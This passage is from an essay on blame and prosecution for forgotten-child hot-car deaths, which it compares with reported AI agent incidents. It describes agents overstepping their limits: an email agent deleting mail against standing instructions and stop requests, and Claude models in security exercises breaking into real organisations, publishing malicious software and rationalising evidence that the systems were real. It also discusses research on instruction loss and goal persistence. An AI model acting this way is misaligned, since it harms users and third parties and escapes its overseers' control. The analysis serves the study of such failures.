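Diamond compares a forgetful driver to a sleepwalker, but the law treats them differently. The Code does not count movements made while asleep among the voluntary acts that can support a conviction, because a sleepwalker does not control them. A driver who has forgotten a child still stops at red lights, talks on the phone and chooses a parking space. If a colleague asked the right question, the driver would run to the car, whereas a sleepwalker would have to be woken first. Both are unaware of a crucial fact, but the law has no general rule that such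 ignorance excuses.

Diamond's research still matters under the Code because it bears on the third condition. If a lapse like Jewell's can happen to attentive people under ordinary pressure, it is harder to call hers a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Texas defines criminal negligence in nearly the same terms as the Code. In *Ives v. State*, a Texas court reversed the conviction of a mother whose child had died in a hot car. Jewell won because her jury never had to decide whether she knew the baby was there. That argument would not defeat a charge of criminal negligence in Texas, where the prosecution doesn't have to prove awareness. A Texas parent charged with it needs to show that the lapse was not gross, which is a better question for a court because it is about how badly the parent failed. Georgia's charge against the mother in Lawrenceville combines the two approaches, since it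 is a form of felony murder based on an offence that requires criminal negligence.

### Missing the risk and missing the fact

Russell Covey, a law professor at Georgia State University, thinks that even criminal negligence fits these parents badly. In *Gwinnett baby hot car death was a horrible tragedy* (2026), a response to the Lawrenceville charges, he writes that he asks his criminal law students every year whether such a parent should face a homicide charge, and that many instinctively answer yes.

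He argues that negligent people ordinarily know the facts that make their conduct dangerous but miss the danger. A speeding driver knows how fast he is going and thinks he can control the car. A gun owner knows that his guns are not locked away, but it never occurs to him that children might get at them. But a parent who has forgotten a child believes that the back seat is empty, so she isn't underestimating a risk to the child.

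The Code's wording gives Covey some support, since under it the failure to perceive a risk is judged in light of "the circumstances known to" the person. Locking a car you believe is empty on a summer morning shouldn't alarm anyone. But the Code also covers the risk that some fact already exists, so it can apply to people who are ignorant of that fact. For example, if a hunter fires at a movement in the bushes, sure that it is a deer, and kills a walker, few people would think it strange to prosecute him for negligence.

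The hunter does differ from the parent, because he knew he was firing at something he couldn't see clearly, and that should have made him check. So the best version of Covey's argument is that people are criminally negligent only if something they were aware of should have prompted them to look closer. Jewell was aware that she had arrived in a hurry and had three children to feed, which would prompt a person to go indoors rather than check the car.

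A prosecutor can answer that Jewell did know Ariya was in the car. Brooke had put the baby there 15 minutes earlier, and Jewell could have said so at once if anyone had asked. Under this definition, the case depends on whether a person "knows" a fact that is stored in memory but doesn't come to mind, and the definition leaves that question open. The Pennsylvania court answered no in the case of the forgotten pill, but it was deciding a different issue, whether an act was knowing.

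The capacity theorists Clarke, Murray and Vargas hold that the parent is open to blame because she has the information, while Covey excuses her because it doesn't come to mind when she needs it. Both descriptions of her memory are accurate, but they can support different conclusions because Clarke is discussing blame and Covey is discussing prison. A husband who forgets to buy milk may deserve a complaint from his wife, but nobody thinks he should be prosecuted.

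### Hart against Alexander and Ferzan

H. L. A. Hart gave the classic defence of punishing negligence in his 1961 essay *Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility*. Some lawyers had argued that a person whose mind was blank about a danger could not have helped what happened. Hart thought they had confused not thinking with being unable to think. He asked whether the accused had failed to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and whether the accused could have taken them, given their own capacities. If the answer to both is yes, he saw nothing unfair in punishment, because the accused had the ability and a fair opportunity to obey the law.

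One of Hart's examples is a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and says after the crash that he didn't stop to think about the 10:15 train. If his memory is normal, we won't accept that he couldn't help it. The signalman is a much easier case than Jewell, since he left his post for a game and she was doing her job. Hart's second question is also hard to answer about her. She had looked after children since she was 17, so she could clearly remember babies in general, but that is weak evidence that she could have remembered Ariya in those few minutes.

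Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan reject punishment for negligence in their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They think people deserve punishment only for choosing, without good enough reason, to impose a risk they are aware of. Being able to take precautions doesn't help someone who sees no reason to take them. At 8:00 Jewell knew about the baby but had no plan to leave her in the car, and at 8:15 she left her there without thinking of her. She didn't choose to endanger Ariya at either time.

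Alexander and Ferzan also argue that the reasonable person is an arbitrary standard, because we have to decide which of the accused's features this imaginary person shares. If the reasonable nanny shares everything about Jewell, including what was on her mind, she forgets the baby too. If she shares only the facts of the case, she never forgets anyone, and every lapse is a crime. They see no principled way to choose a standard between these two.

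Hart's second question is a partial reply, because the imaginary person in it has the accused's own abilities without the lapse. But we can't use it to decide how tired, hurried or distracted that person should be, which is usually what is disputed in hot-car cases.

Alexander and Ferzan's position clears the signalman if he really didn't think of the train, and the hunter if he never considered that a person might be in the bushes. Few legislatures would accept that. But a court need not choose between the two theories in cases of forgetful caregivers, because someone who agrees with Hart that negligence can be a crime can still hold that a momentary lapse by an otherwise careful person is not gross negligence.

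### Would the threat of prison save children?

Someone might defend sending Jewell to prison as a warning to others, even if she did not deserve it. Kids and Car Safety argues in its brief for her appeal that this can't work, because deterrence assumes a choice and nobody chooses to forget. It adds that prosecutions have not reduced the number of deaths. This is weak evidence. Although the number has been fairly steady, it might have risen without prosecutions, and the group does not compare places that prosecute often with places that don't.

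Hart thought that threats can work on negligent people, even if they don't consider the threat at the moment of the mistake. Fear of punishment can make people try harder in general to pay attention and check what they are doing. A parent who feared prison might choose to start putting a bag on the back seat.

A parent who dismissed the danger would not feel the threat, however. Using the earlier figure of one death from forgetting for every 180,000 births, and Kids and Car Safety's figure that 31% of these deaths end in a conviction, the chance that a baby's birth will lead to such a conviction is:

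(1 ÷ 180,000) × 0.31 ≈ 1 in 580,000

Parents already face a risk more than three times as large that their child will die this way, which most of them would find far worse than prison. If that doesn't persuade them to set a reminder, a smaller chance of a lesser harm is unlikely to. Rollins had worked at Kids and Car Safety for 12 years when, she told HuffPost, she forgot to take her own three-month-old to day care and drove towards home with him in the back until he woke and made a noise.

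The threat of punishment might do more with organisations. The manager of a day care that runs vans can write a checklist in the office, with a clear head, and has a business reason to do so. But that supports regulating or fining the organisation, not jailing a nanny. Ariya's family has also worked on prevention. Her parents and grandparents joined officials in Tallahassee in April 2025 to warn about hot cars, according to *State Leaders Raise Awareness About the Dangers of Hot Cars* (2025), a release from the state's highway safety department (FLHSMV).

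Prosecution may also lead to more deaths. Kids and Car Safety says prosecution makes other parents complacent and discourages honest reporting and emergency calls. It is plausible that people stay silent or delay calling for help, but the group offers little direct evidence of this.

### Who faces charges

The best available figures on outcomes come from Kids and Car Safety's database of deaths between 1990 and 2024. They cover children whose caregivers unknowingly left them. The middle row is the total minus the other two rows.

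| Outcome | United States | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| No criminal charge | 42% | 29% |
| Neither of the other outcomes | 27% | 26% |
| Conviction | 31% | 45% |

The group published these numbers in support of Jewell's appeal, and its staff decided which deaths counted as unknowing. Florida's percentages also rest on far fewer deaths than the national ones. Still, the gap between them is large. If everyone in the middle row faced a charge, prosecutors convicted about 53% of those they charged nationally and 63% in Florida. Florida's higher overall conviction rate would then come about equally from charging more people and from convicting more of those it charged. In August 2026, HuffPost reported that seven of the year's 15 deaths from forgetting so far had led to felony charges.

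Rollins says that caregivers are more likely than parents to face charges, and that drug or alcohol use also makes a charge more likely, but she gave HuffPost no rates for either. One likely reason parents are charged less often is that some prosecutors think a grieving parent has suffered enough. Another is that the child's parents may want a sitter prosecuted, whereas a parent who forgets is part of the bereaved family. Brooke told the court at sentencing that Jewell had shown no remorse, while Jewell's supporters said she was consumed by guilt.

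Neither reason has much to do with how culpable the person was. Hart's questions have the same answers for a sitter and a parent if both had the same memory and the same morning. A paid carer has agreed to watch the child, but a parent's duty is at least as strong. The families had been close enough to vacation together. Jewell's lawyer, Christine Monta, told HuffPost that calling someone a murderer "completely forecloses the possibility of forgiveness or reconciliation."

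An offence with no mental element gives prosecutors even more discretion. Once a child has died, the facts that establish guilt are usually beyond dispute, so the decision to charge almost settles the outcome. The Sentencing Project (2025), which opposes excessive punishment, and a group of law professors argued in a brief supporting Jewell that this makes bias more likely.

In *Hot-Car Deaths and Forgotten-Baby Syndrome* (2020), Erika Breitfeld, a former prosecutor who teaches criminal law, suggests that prosecutors could be more consistent if they sorted parents into three categories: those who truly forgot the child, those who knowingly left the child because they didn't understand how fast a car heats up, and those who killed the child intentionally or through criminal negligence. She argues that parents in the first category should not be prosecuted, and that prosecutors should use public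 education to reduce deaths in the first two.

The categories would have helped Jewell, who clearly belongs in the first if it covers paid carers. But by putting criminal negligence in the third category, Breitfeld assumes that truly forgetting a child is never criminally negligent. Ellen, the invented mother, truly forgot her son, but she did so a month after a near miss and had done nothing to prevent another. A prosecutor could argue that ignoring such a clear warning was a gross departure from reasonable care. Prosecutors therefore need to know what a parent had reason to expect, as well as whether the parent forgot.

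## Two AI agents that missed the harm they were doing

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as sorting someone's email. In two incidents reported in 2026, agents worked through their tasks quite competently while doing harm that should have made them stop. Nobody died in either incident, but both look a little like a parent driving the usual route to work with a forgotten child in the back seat. Whether we should judge such agents as we judge the parent depends partly on what went wrong inside them.

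### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, so her job is to make AI systems do what people want. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then tried it on her real inbox.

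Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces the user's account. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This was a standing instruction, a rule given at the start and meant to apply throughout the task.

The agent began deleting email anyway. Yue's screenshot of the chat shows her asking at 6:00pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. It kept issuing commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

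It is unclear how many emails she lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it tried to delete emails. The command in the screenshot would not have deleted recent messages.

Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger "compaction", which shortens the agent's working text, and that her instruction was lost as a result. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits how these agents work. It does not explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop", and Yue's messages were longer. The program may have held them back while the agent was busy, or the agent may have received them and carried on.

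### How a summary loses a rule

The language model that drives an agent has no separate memory of the session. At each step it processes the text so far, including the user's messages, its own earlier messages and the results of its commands, and produces the next piece. It can process only a limited number of tokens at once, each roughly three-quarters of a word. When the text nears the limit, the program running the agent usually has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary.

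If the summary omits a rule, the model loses it unless the user repeats it or the program has stored it somewhere else. OpenClaw has a file for lasting notes, but Yue had typed her rule into the chat. When she complained, the agent wrote that she had a right to be upset and that it would save the rule permanently. That reply is poor evidence that the agent still had the rule before she complained, because it could have learned the rule from her complaint.

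Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned Yue's story into an experiment. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Compaction happened once the text passed 100,000 tokens, about two-thirds of the way through the inbox. They then resumed each of 20 sessions five times, with messages such as "Keep going" that gave no permission to delete anything.

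| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 resumed sessions whose summary had lost the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). These rates are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule.

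Wang and colleagues had no sessions that ran past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so the first two rows differ in more than the summary. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same summaries and mailboxes. Repeating the rule prevented more than half of the failures, but in the other 13 sessions the agent deleted email even though the user had just repeated the rule. In one, it wrote an approval that no user had given, and in another it asked for confirmation and deleted messages at the same time. Losing the instruction is therefore an important cause of such failures but not the only one.

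In a larger test on chats, tool use and research sessions, the summarising methods kept an average of 17% of the rules that Wang and colleagues had planted, because at 100,000 tokens the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the original, like a short novel reduced to a page. Many of the planted rules sat in long conversations that Wang and colleagues had stitched together from shorter ones on similar topics, so a rule from an early piece may have looked like part of a finished task. But the best method still kept only 28.6% of the rules that people had written into real requests for software changes.

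Stronger models do better, though not reliably. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write something original. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Even so, summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for the newer GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The losses built up because each summary drew on the one before. On average, about 0.9 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.9 by the tenth, although part of this rise may reflect which models summarized most often.

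Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary tends to keep what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a rule against touching something, but it can't be relied on to continue correctly.

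The loss is also hard for users to notice. In the same study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well on their tasks whether compaction came early or late. An agent that has lost a prohibition may therefore still do well on everything its user checks. However, the agents that broke the rules in these tests began doing so before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start the cheating.

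### When the rule is still in the text

A rule can also lose its influence without disappearing. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes deletion, where compaction removes a rule, from dilution, where the rule remains but competes with a growing amount of other text. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test built from simulated conversations, models followed instructions less accurately as conversations grew longer, even when they had only one instruction.

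In long sessions, AI agents seem more likely to stop following prohibitions than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a long session of fixing software faults under eight rules. Three required the agent to do something, such as starting each message with a status label, and five forbade something. The agents kept following the requirements but broke the prohibitions more often as the session went on. One model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no prohibitions in 363 trials, so the decline is not inevitable.

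The difference may arise because an agent that labels every message keeps adding examples of the rule to its recent text. An agent that obeys a prohibition usually leaves no such examples, and the only statement of the rule gets further back as the text grows.

Being able to repeat a rule is also different from following it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests whether a model keeps following a rule it still has access to when a user applies ordinary social pressure to break it. Similarly, the students in Einstein and colleagues' experiments sometimes failed to press the key even though they could state the instruction about the red screen.

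### Security tests that reached real systems

The second case involves Claude, Anthropic's family of models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers seven test runs in which four Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems. The runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also did not list the systems that were part of the exercise.

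Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers install from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, one of them leaked a password, and the model used that password to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

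A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched for the target, tried to get into neighbouring systems and got into one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a system that had nothing to do with the exercise.

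Anthropic reported the first three cases in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 runs. It found the fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious. Its findings deserve some caution because it was investigating its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, conduct its own investigation. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the public versions have. Anthropic found no sign that any of them tried to hide what they had done.

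### Evidence that the model explained away

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, the notes a model produces before each action, and the company took this at face value. In September, the company concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. The models had seen a lot of evidence that the systems were real but interpreted it in ways that let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

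The best evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic's researchers took each result Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its notes from the original run, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. It treated the result as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for the rest. When real security scanners installed its software, for example, it treated them in its notes as scripted characters in the exercise.

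The long run seems to have affected how Mythos 5 read the evidence, since fresh copies could tell the difference. The internal research model showed a milder form of the same pattern. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model judged 31% to be real in the notes it wrote while deciding the question.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with edited text. Just before the model committed to publishing the software, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged in its notes that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. When the researchers instead inserted an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way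 to publish the package.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in its notes that the website was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it because the name matched and the site was reachable. In replays, further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice that outsiders had no permission to enter cut the rate at which the model made any contact with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was fairly responsive to evidence about permission, but on its own it almost never asked who had given permission.

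Another set of replays measured how quickly an instruction loses its force. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in bounds, and then checked whether it stopped:

| Steps the model took after the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

It never stopped without a reminder. Three steps add very little text to a run of more than 1,800 actions, so dilution alone probably doesn't explain this. Anthropic suggests a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing.

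A result from the original run fits this idea. The researchers paused the record at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Around the time it settled on its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure was near zero by the time it published the software, then jumped back to about 40% after the second compaction. One explanation is that the summary removed much of the text that had been leading the model to continue. Compaction probably removed the most important rule from Yue's agent, but here it may have briefly made the model more candid. The first compaction had no such effect, so this is only a guess.

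It is harder to say whether the model in any sense knew the systems were real. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words detected signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's notes described the environment as simulated. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

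### The pull towards finishing

All of these agents kept to the job they had been given. Yue's agent was clearing an inbox, and the Claude models were looking for a hidden piece of information. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of persistence in agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They call it blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in the circumstances.

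The researchers designed 90 tasks of three kinds. Some looked harmless until the agent opened a file. One of these asked it to post a document's contents as a comment on someone's page, and the document contained a death threat. Others left out something the agent needed to know. One asked it to run a script to tidy a folder without mentioning that the folder held two scripts, and an agent that guessed could delete every file. The remaining tasks were contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by letting everyone read and change them.

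Across nine models, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks on average and completed it in 41.3%. Another AI model judged the runs and agreed with human raters about 94% of the time on a sample of 48. The agents often failed to stop when there was good reason to, but the rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour.

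In their written reasoning, some agents worked out where to click without considering whether to click at all. In other runs, an agent described the danger accurately and went ahead anyway, sometimes giving the user's request as the reason. Instructions to pause and reflect before each step cut the rate from 63% to 21% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84% to 44% for GPT-4.1.

Training is a plausible source of this persistence. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so makes the behaviour in them more likely. If a model is rewarded only for finishing, training never reinforces stopping. Anthropic found some support for this in its own records. Faults in some of its training tasks had made the intended solution unavailable, and models responded by inventing data or guessing passwords, sometimes noting, correctly, that the website was only a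 mock-up.

Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training, however, and became rarer as training went on. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. Its most informative evidence concerns exercises that reward a model only for accepting that a task is impossible. The company left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. A version of the model trained on more exercises about respecting limits averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

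Permission to stop also helps. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with an added note that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. Even without the note, the early Opus 4.6 had tried several times to give up, so a model can sometimes resist the pull towards finishing.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in simulated exercises that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took one in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run where the newer models took such an action, they wrote in their notes that the environment was fake, which was true this time.

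### Deleted, not retrieved, discounted

Both incidents differ from fatal forgetting in what happened to the crucial information. Amaya sorts mistakes by what would correct them, which makes this difference clear.

| | A parent who forgets | Yue's agent | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial information | The child is in the car | Ask before acting | These systems are real |
| What happened to it | Stored but not retrieved | Probably deleted | Seen but discounted |
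| What corrects the mistake | Almost any reminder | Repeating the rule, usually | A blunt statement of fact |

A parent who has forgotten a child needs only a hint to remember. When the sitter asked about Bryce, she didn't tell Balfour where he was, but Balfour remembered the rest. If compaction had removed Yue's rule, her agent could not have recalled it from a hint such as "Is there anything you should do first?" It might have guessed that it should ask permission, or searched an old log if it had one, but otherwise Yue would have had to state the rule again. In that respect, the agent is more like a parent who lost the plan to a stroke than one who forgot it.

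Mythos 5 already had the information it needed to notice the harm, and questioning it had surprisingly little effect. When Anthropic's researchers got it to admit some chance of real harm and asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A parent who admitted even a small chance that the child was still in the car would go and look.

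The closest human parallel to Mythos 5 comes later in the parent's day. Balfour was sure that Bryce was at the sitter's, so a missed call from the sitter did not worry her. Like Mythos 5, she interpreted a clue to fit a mistaken belief. But she had only one ambiguous clue, while most of the evidence Mythos 5 received looked real to a copy of the same model. Mythos 5's plan could also go ahead only if the evidence was wrong, whereas nothing Balfour wanted to do that afternoon depended on Bryce being at the sitter's.

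The agents that most resemble the forgetful parent are probably those that stop following an instruction still present in their text. A fresh reminder often gets them to follow it again. The likeness is limited because the model processes the text containing the rule at every step, while the parent's plan is out of mind altogether. Parents also tend to forget something they had to do, whereas the agents in the long software session kept doing what their rules required but stopped following the prohibitions.

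## Should such an AI agent be judged like the forgetful parent?

An agent that stops following a rule still in its text behaves a little like a parent who drives past the day care, but that doesn't mean we should judge them alike. People who blame the parent point to too little care, an ability the parent didn't use, or an earlier fault. We can look for each of these in an agent, though the search differs, partly because researchers can repeat the same events a hundred times with an agent but not with a parent.

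### Care that shows only in behaviour

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) applies the quality-of-will view to machines. The authors imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he comes upon a man lying in a narrow lane. His passengers are deep in conversation, nobody is watching, and turning round would take time, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal on the road is profit, does the same for the same reason. They argue that if indifference is enough to make Travis blameworthy, it is enough to make Tesber blameworthy too.

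Altehenger and colleagues answer the likely objection that only Travis is really indifferent by treating care as a kind of desire. On one theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems learn from rewards. Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people explains what it does, because its designers could easily have given it that desire, and it would then have stopped. They think a toddler or a dog is different because neither could easily have acquired such a desire.

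Researchers can test part of this in a real agent, whereas nobody can raise a second Miles Harrison with slightly more concern for his son and see whether he remembers. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on respecting limits showed less biased reasoning. That result doesn't show that the extra training gave the model a desire, because it may have learned only a narrow habit.

Yue's agent is harder to judge than Tesber, which detects the man and drives on. If the agent's summary had lost her rule, concern for her wishes could not have restored it. Losing the rule doesn't completely excuse the agent, though, because a considerate assistant with no instructions about deleting might still have asked before trashing everything older than a certain date. Wang and colleagues' tests provide better evidence of something like indifference, since the agent sometimes deleted email even though the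 user had just repeated the rule.

A parent's lapse is one event in a life full of other evidence. Harrison's three trips to Russia show what Chase meant to him, whatever happened on one drive. An agent has no comparable history, and its apologies are weak evidence because a model can write them whether or not they reflect any concern. The remaining evidence is its behaviour over many runs, and that record can be far more detailed than any parent's. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder. If Harrison could relive his drive 100 times and never turned off for the day care, nobody would call it a one-off slip.

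A high failure rate shows that the fault lies in the agent and not in bad luck, but we would still have to find out whether that fault is a lack of care. A man with a failing memory might miss the turning every time and still adore his son.

Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, all with the same faults, though chance makes their behaviour vary. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether we would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. One copy's failure is good evidence of how the others will behave. But it would be strange to blame them all for it, because most of them have done nothing, and we don't blame a man for what his identical twin did even if he would probably have done it too.

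Altehenger and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They argue that it is fitting to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, a kind of responsibility philosophers call attributability. They leave out resentment and don't say that Tesber deserves punishment. The dispute about forgetful parents is over accountability, so even if their argument succeeds, it does not show that an AI agent should be judged like the parent.

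### Could the agent have brought the rule to mind?

The capacity view looks more promising for the comparison because it doesn't require bad will. Murray and Vargas base vigilance on the human brain's control system, but a footnote to *Vigilance and Control* allows that beings with completely different neurobiological structures could be vigilant too. So a language model doesn't fail their test merely because it has no neurons. But they set such cases aside as intriguing and don't say which would pass.

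Murray uses three dinner companions to show which abilities matter for blame. Josie, an infant, spills food on the carpet, Chuckie, a puppy, soils it, and Paul, an adult roommate, throws his plate at the wall. We blame only Paul, because only he can recognise what others expect of him and act on it. It is hard to say which of the three an AI agent resembles. It can state a user's expectations at least as clearly as Paul could, and it usually meets them, so it has little in common with Chuckie. But agents also break rules that they can state clearly.

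The answer depends on what happened to the rule. If a summary deleted it, the agent resembles Faye, who walked past the store without knowing about the prize, because the agent had no access to the information it needed when it acted. Unlike Faye, the agent once had that information. Murray and Vargas count keeping information available as part of vigilance, and in many systems the agent's own model writes the summary, so the lapse may have come earlier, when the model left the rule out.

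Whether dropping a rule counts as failing to use an ability depends on the model. In tests by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped nearly all of its rules. It seems to have been unable to keep them reliably, and we don't blame people for lacking an ability. Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its rules, so its lapses were more like a forgetful person's.

If the rule is still in the text, the agent resembles Randy, who forgot the bourbon. The agent can still follow the rule, since a reminder often restores the right behaviour at once. A theorist who blames Randy only because he had a capacity he didn't use has no obvious reason to excuse the agent.

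Murray and Vargas require more than ability, though, because they trace the demand for vigilance to a person's commitments. Harrison was committed to being a good father. Yue's agent had no friends and had made no promises before she gave it her inbox, and it could hardly have declined the job. It may have been able to follow her rule without having any commitments that would make the failure count against it.

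Claude Mythos 5 is more like Marie, the engineer who misread clear evidence and kept the bridge open, than like Randy. Fresh copies of the model usually recognised the signs that a system was real, so the model could read such evidence, at least before a long run had influenced it. Ayars blames people for unreasonable judgments more readily than for forgetting. If we applied her view to machines, an agent like this would be a better candidate for blame than one that resembled a forgetful parent.

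### The earlier choices belong to other people

Critics who trace a parent's lapse to an earlier fault look at what that parent did in the hours before, but an agent's lapse traces back mostly to other people's decisions. Developers chose what to reward in training, and programmers decided how the software shortens its text. Yue moved the agent from a test inbox to her real one. At Anthropic, people set up the security tests and wrote the prompts.

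The philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä take this to show that no robot can ever be responsible. Their argument, as Altehenger and colleagues report it, is that engineers give a robot its goals and values, which puts it in the position of a manipulated person. The reply is that a ruthless man is ruthless even if a terrible childhood made him so. That is a good reason to call Tesber ruthless, but it leaves open whether anyone should resent Tesber, and it gives us reason to look at whoever made it ruthless.

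Those people have an advantage that parents lack, because they can measure how often the agent fails. A tester who wants about a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once needs a number of runs equal to roughly three divided by the failure rate:

Agent that fails in 30% of runs: 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 runs

Agent that fails once in 1,000 runs: 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 runs

Parent who forgets once in 110,000 drives: 3 × 110,000 = 330,000 drives

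Ten runs would probably have revealed the problem in Wang and colleagues' agent, and a company can do 3,000 runs overnight. A parent who drives a child 500 times a year would need 660 years to discover their own risk of forgetting the child. This estimate relies on a failure rate guessed from the earlier illustrative figures, but the real rate could be ten times higher and still be too low for any single parent to detect.

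Testing helps only if the test resembles the real task. Yue learned little about the danger from her trial, because the test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. In that respect she was like a parent whose routine has always gone well. The people who build such agents know that long sessions trigger compaction, so they have less excuse for not testing a long session.

A developer may still say that nobody could have foreseen this particular failure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects this defence when its only basis is that the harm came about in a new, complex or obscure way. Fischer and Tognazzini used a similar argument about Jeff, the rude manager. That argument was unconvincing when applied to the Georgia mother, but it is much more convincing when applied to a developer, who can block many mistakes with one measure. If the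 email program deletes nothing until the user clicks a button, it doesn't matter whether the agent lost, ignored or misread the rule.

Sometimes the people in charge may already know the failure rate. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of dead patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that the company used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved, knew that 90% of its denials were wrong, and counted on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made the decisions. The case is unresolved and concerns a prediction tool, not an agent. If the families are right, the company had a much clearer warning than Ellen did when she found her son asleep in the car.

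*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. When an agent does harm, others can demand that the person who set its goals explain and justify those goals, and that person is open to blame only if the answer is inadequate. This fits with tracing, under which an earlier choice can also contribute to a harm without being culpable.

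### Can an AI system be accountable at all?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not the kind of thing that can be responsible. On this account, only agents whose actions express commitments can be responsible, and making a commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's words. The model computes probabilities for the next token and a random process picks one, and Keshet denies that this amounts to choosing the output or taking ownership of it.

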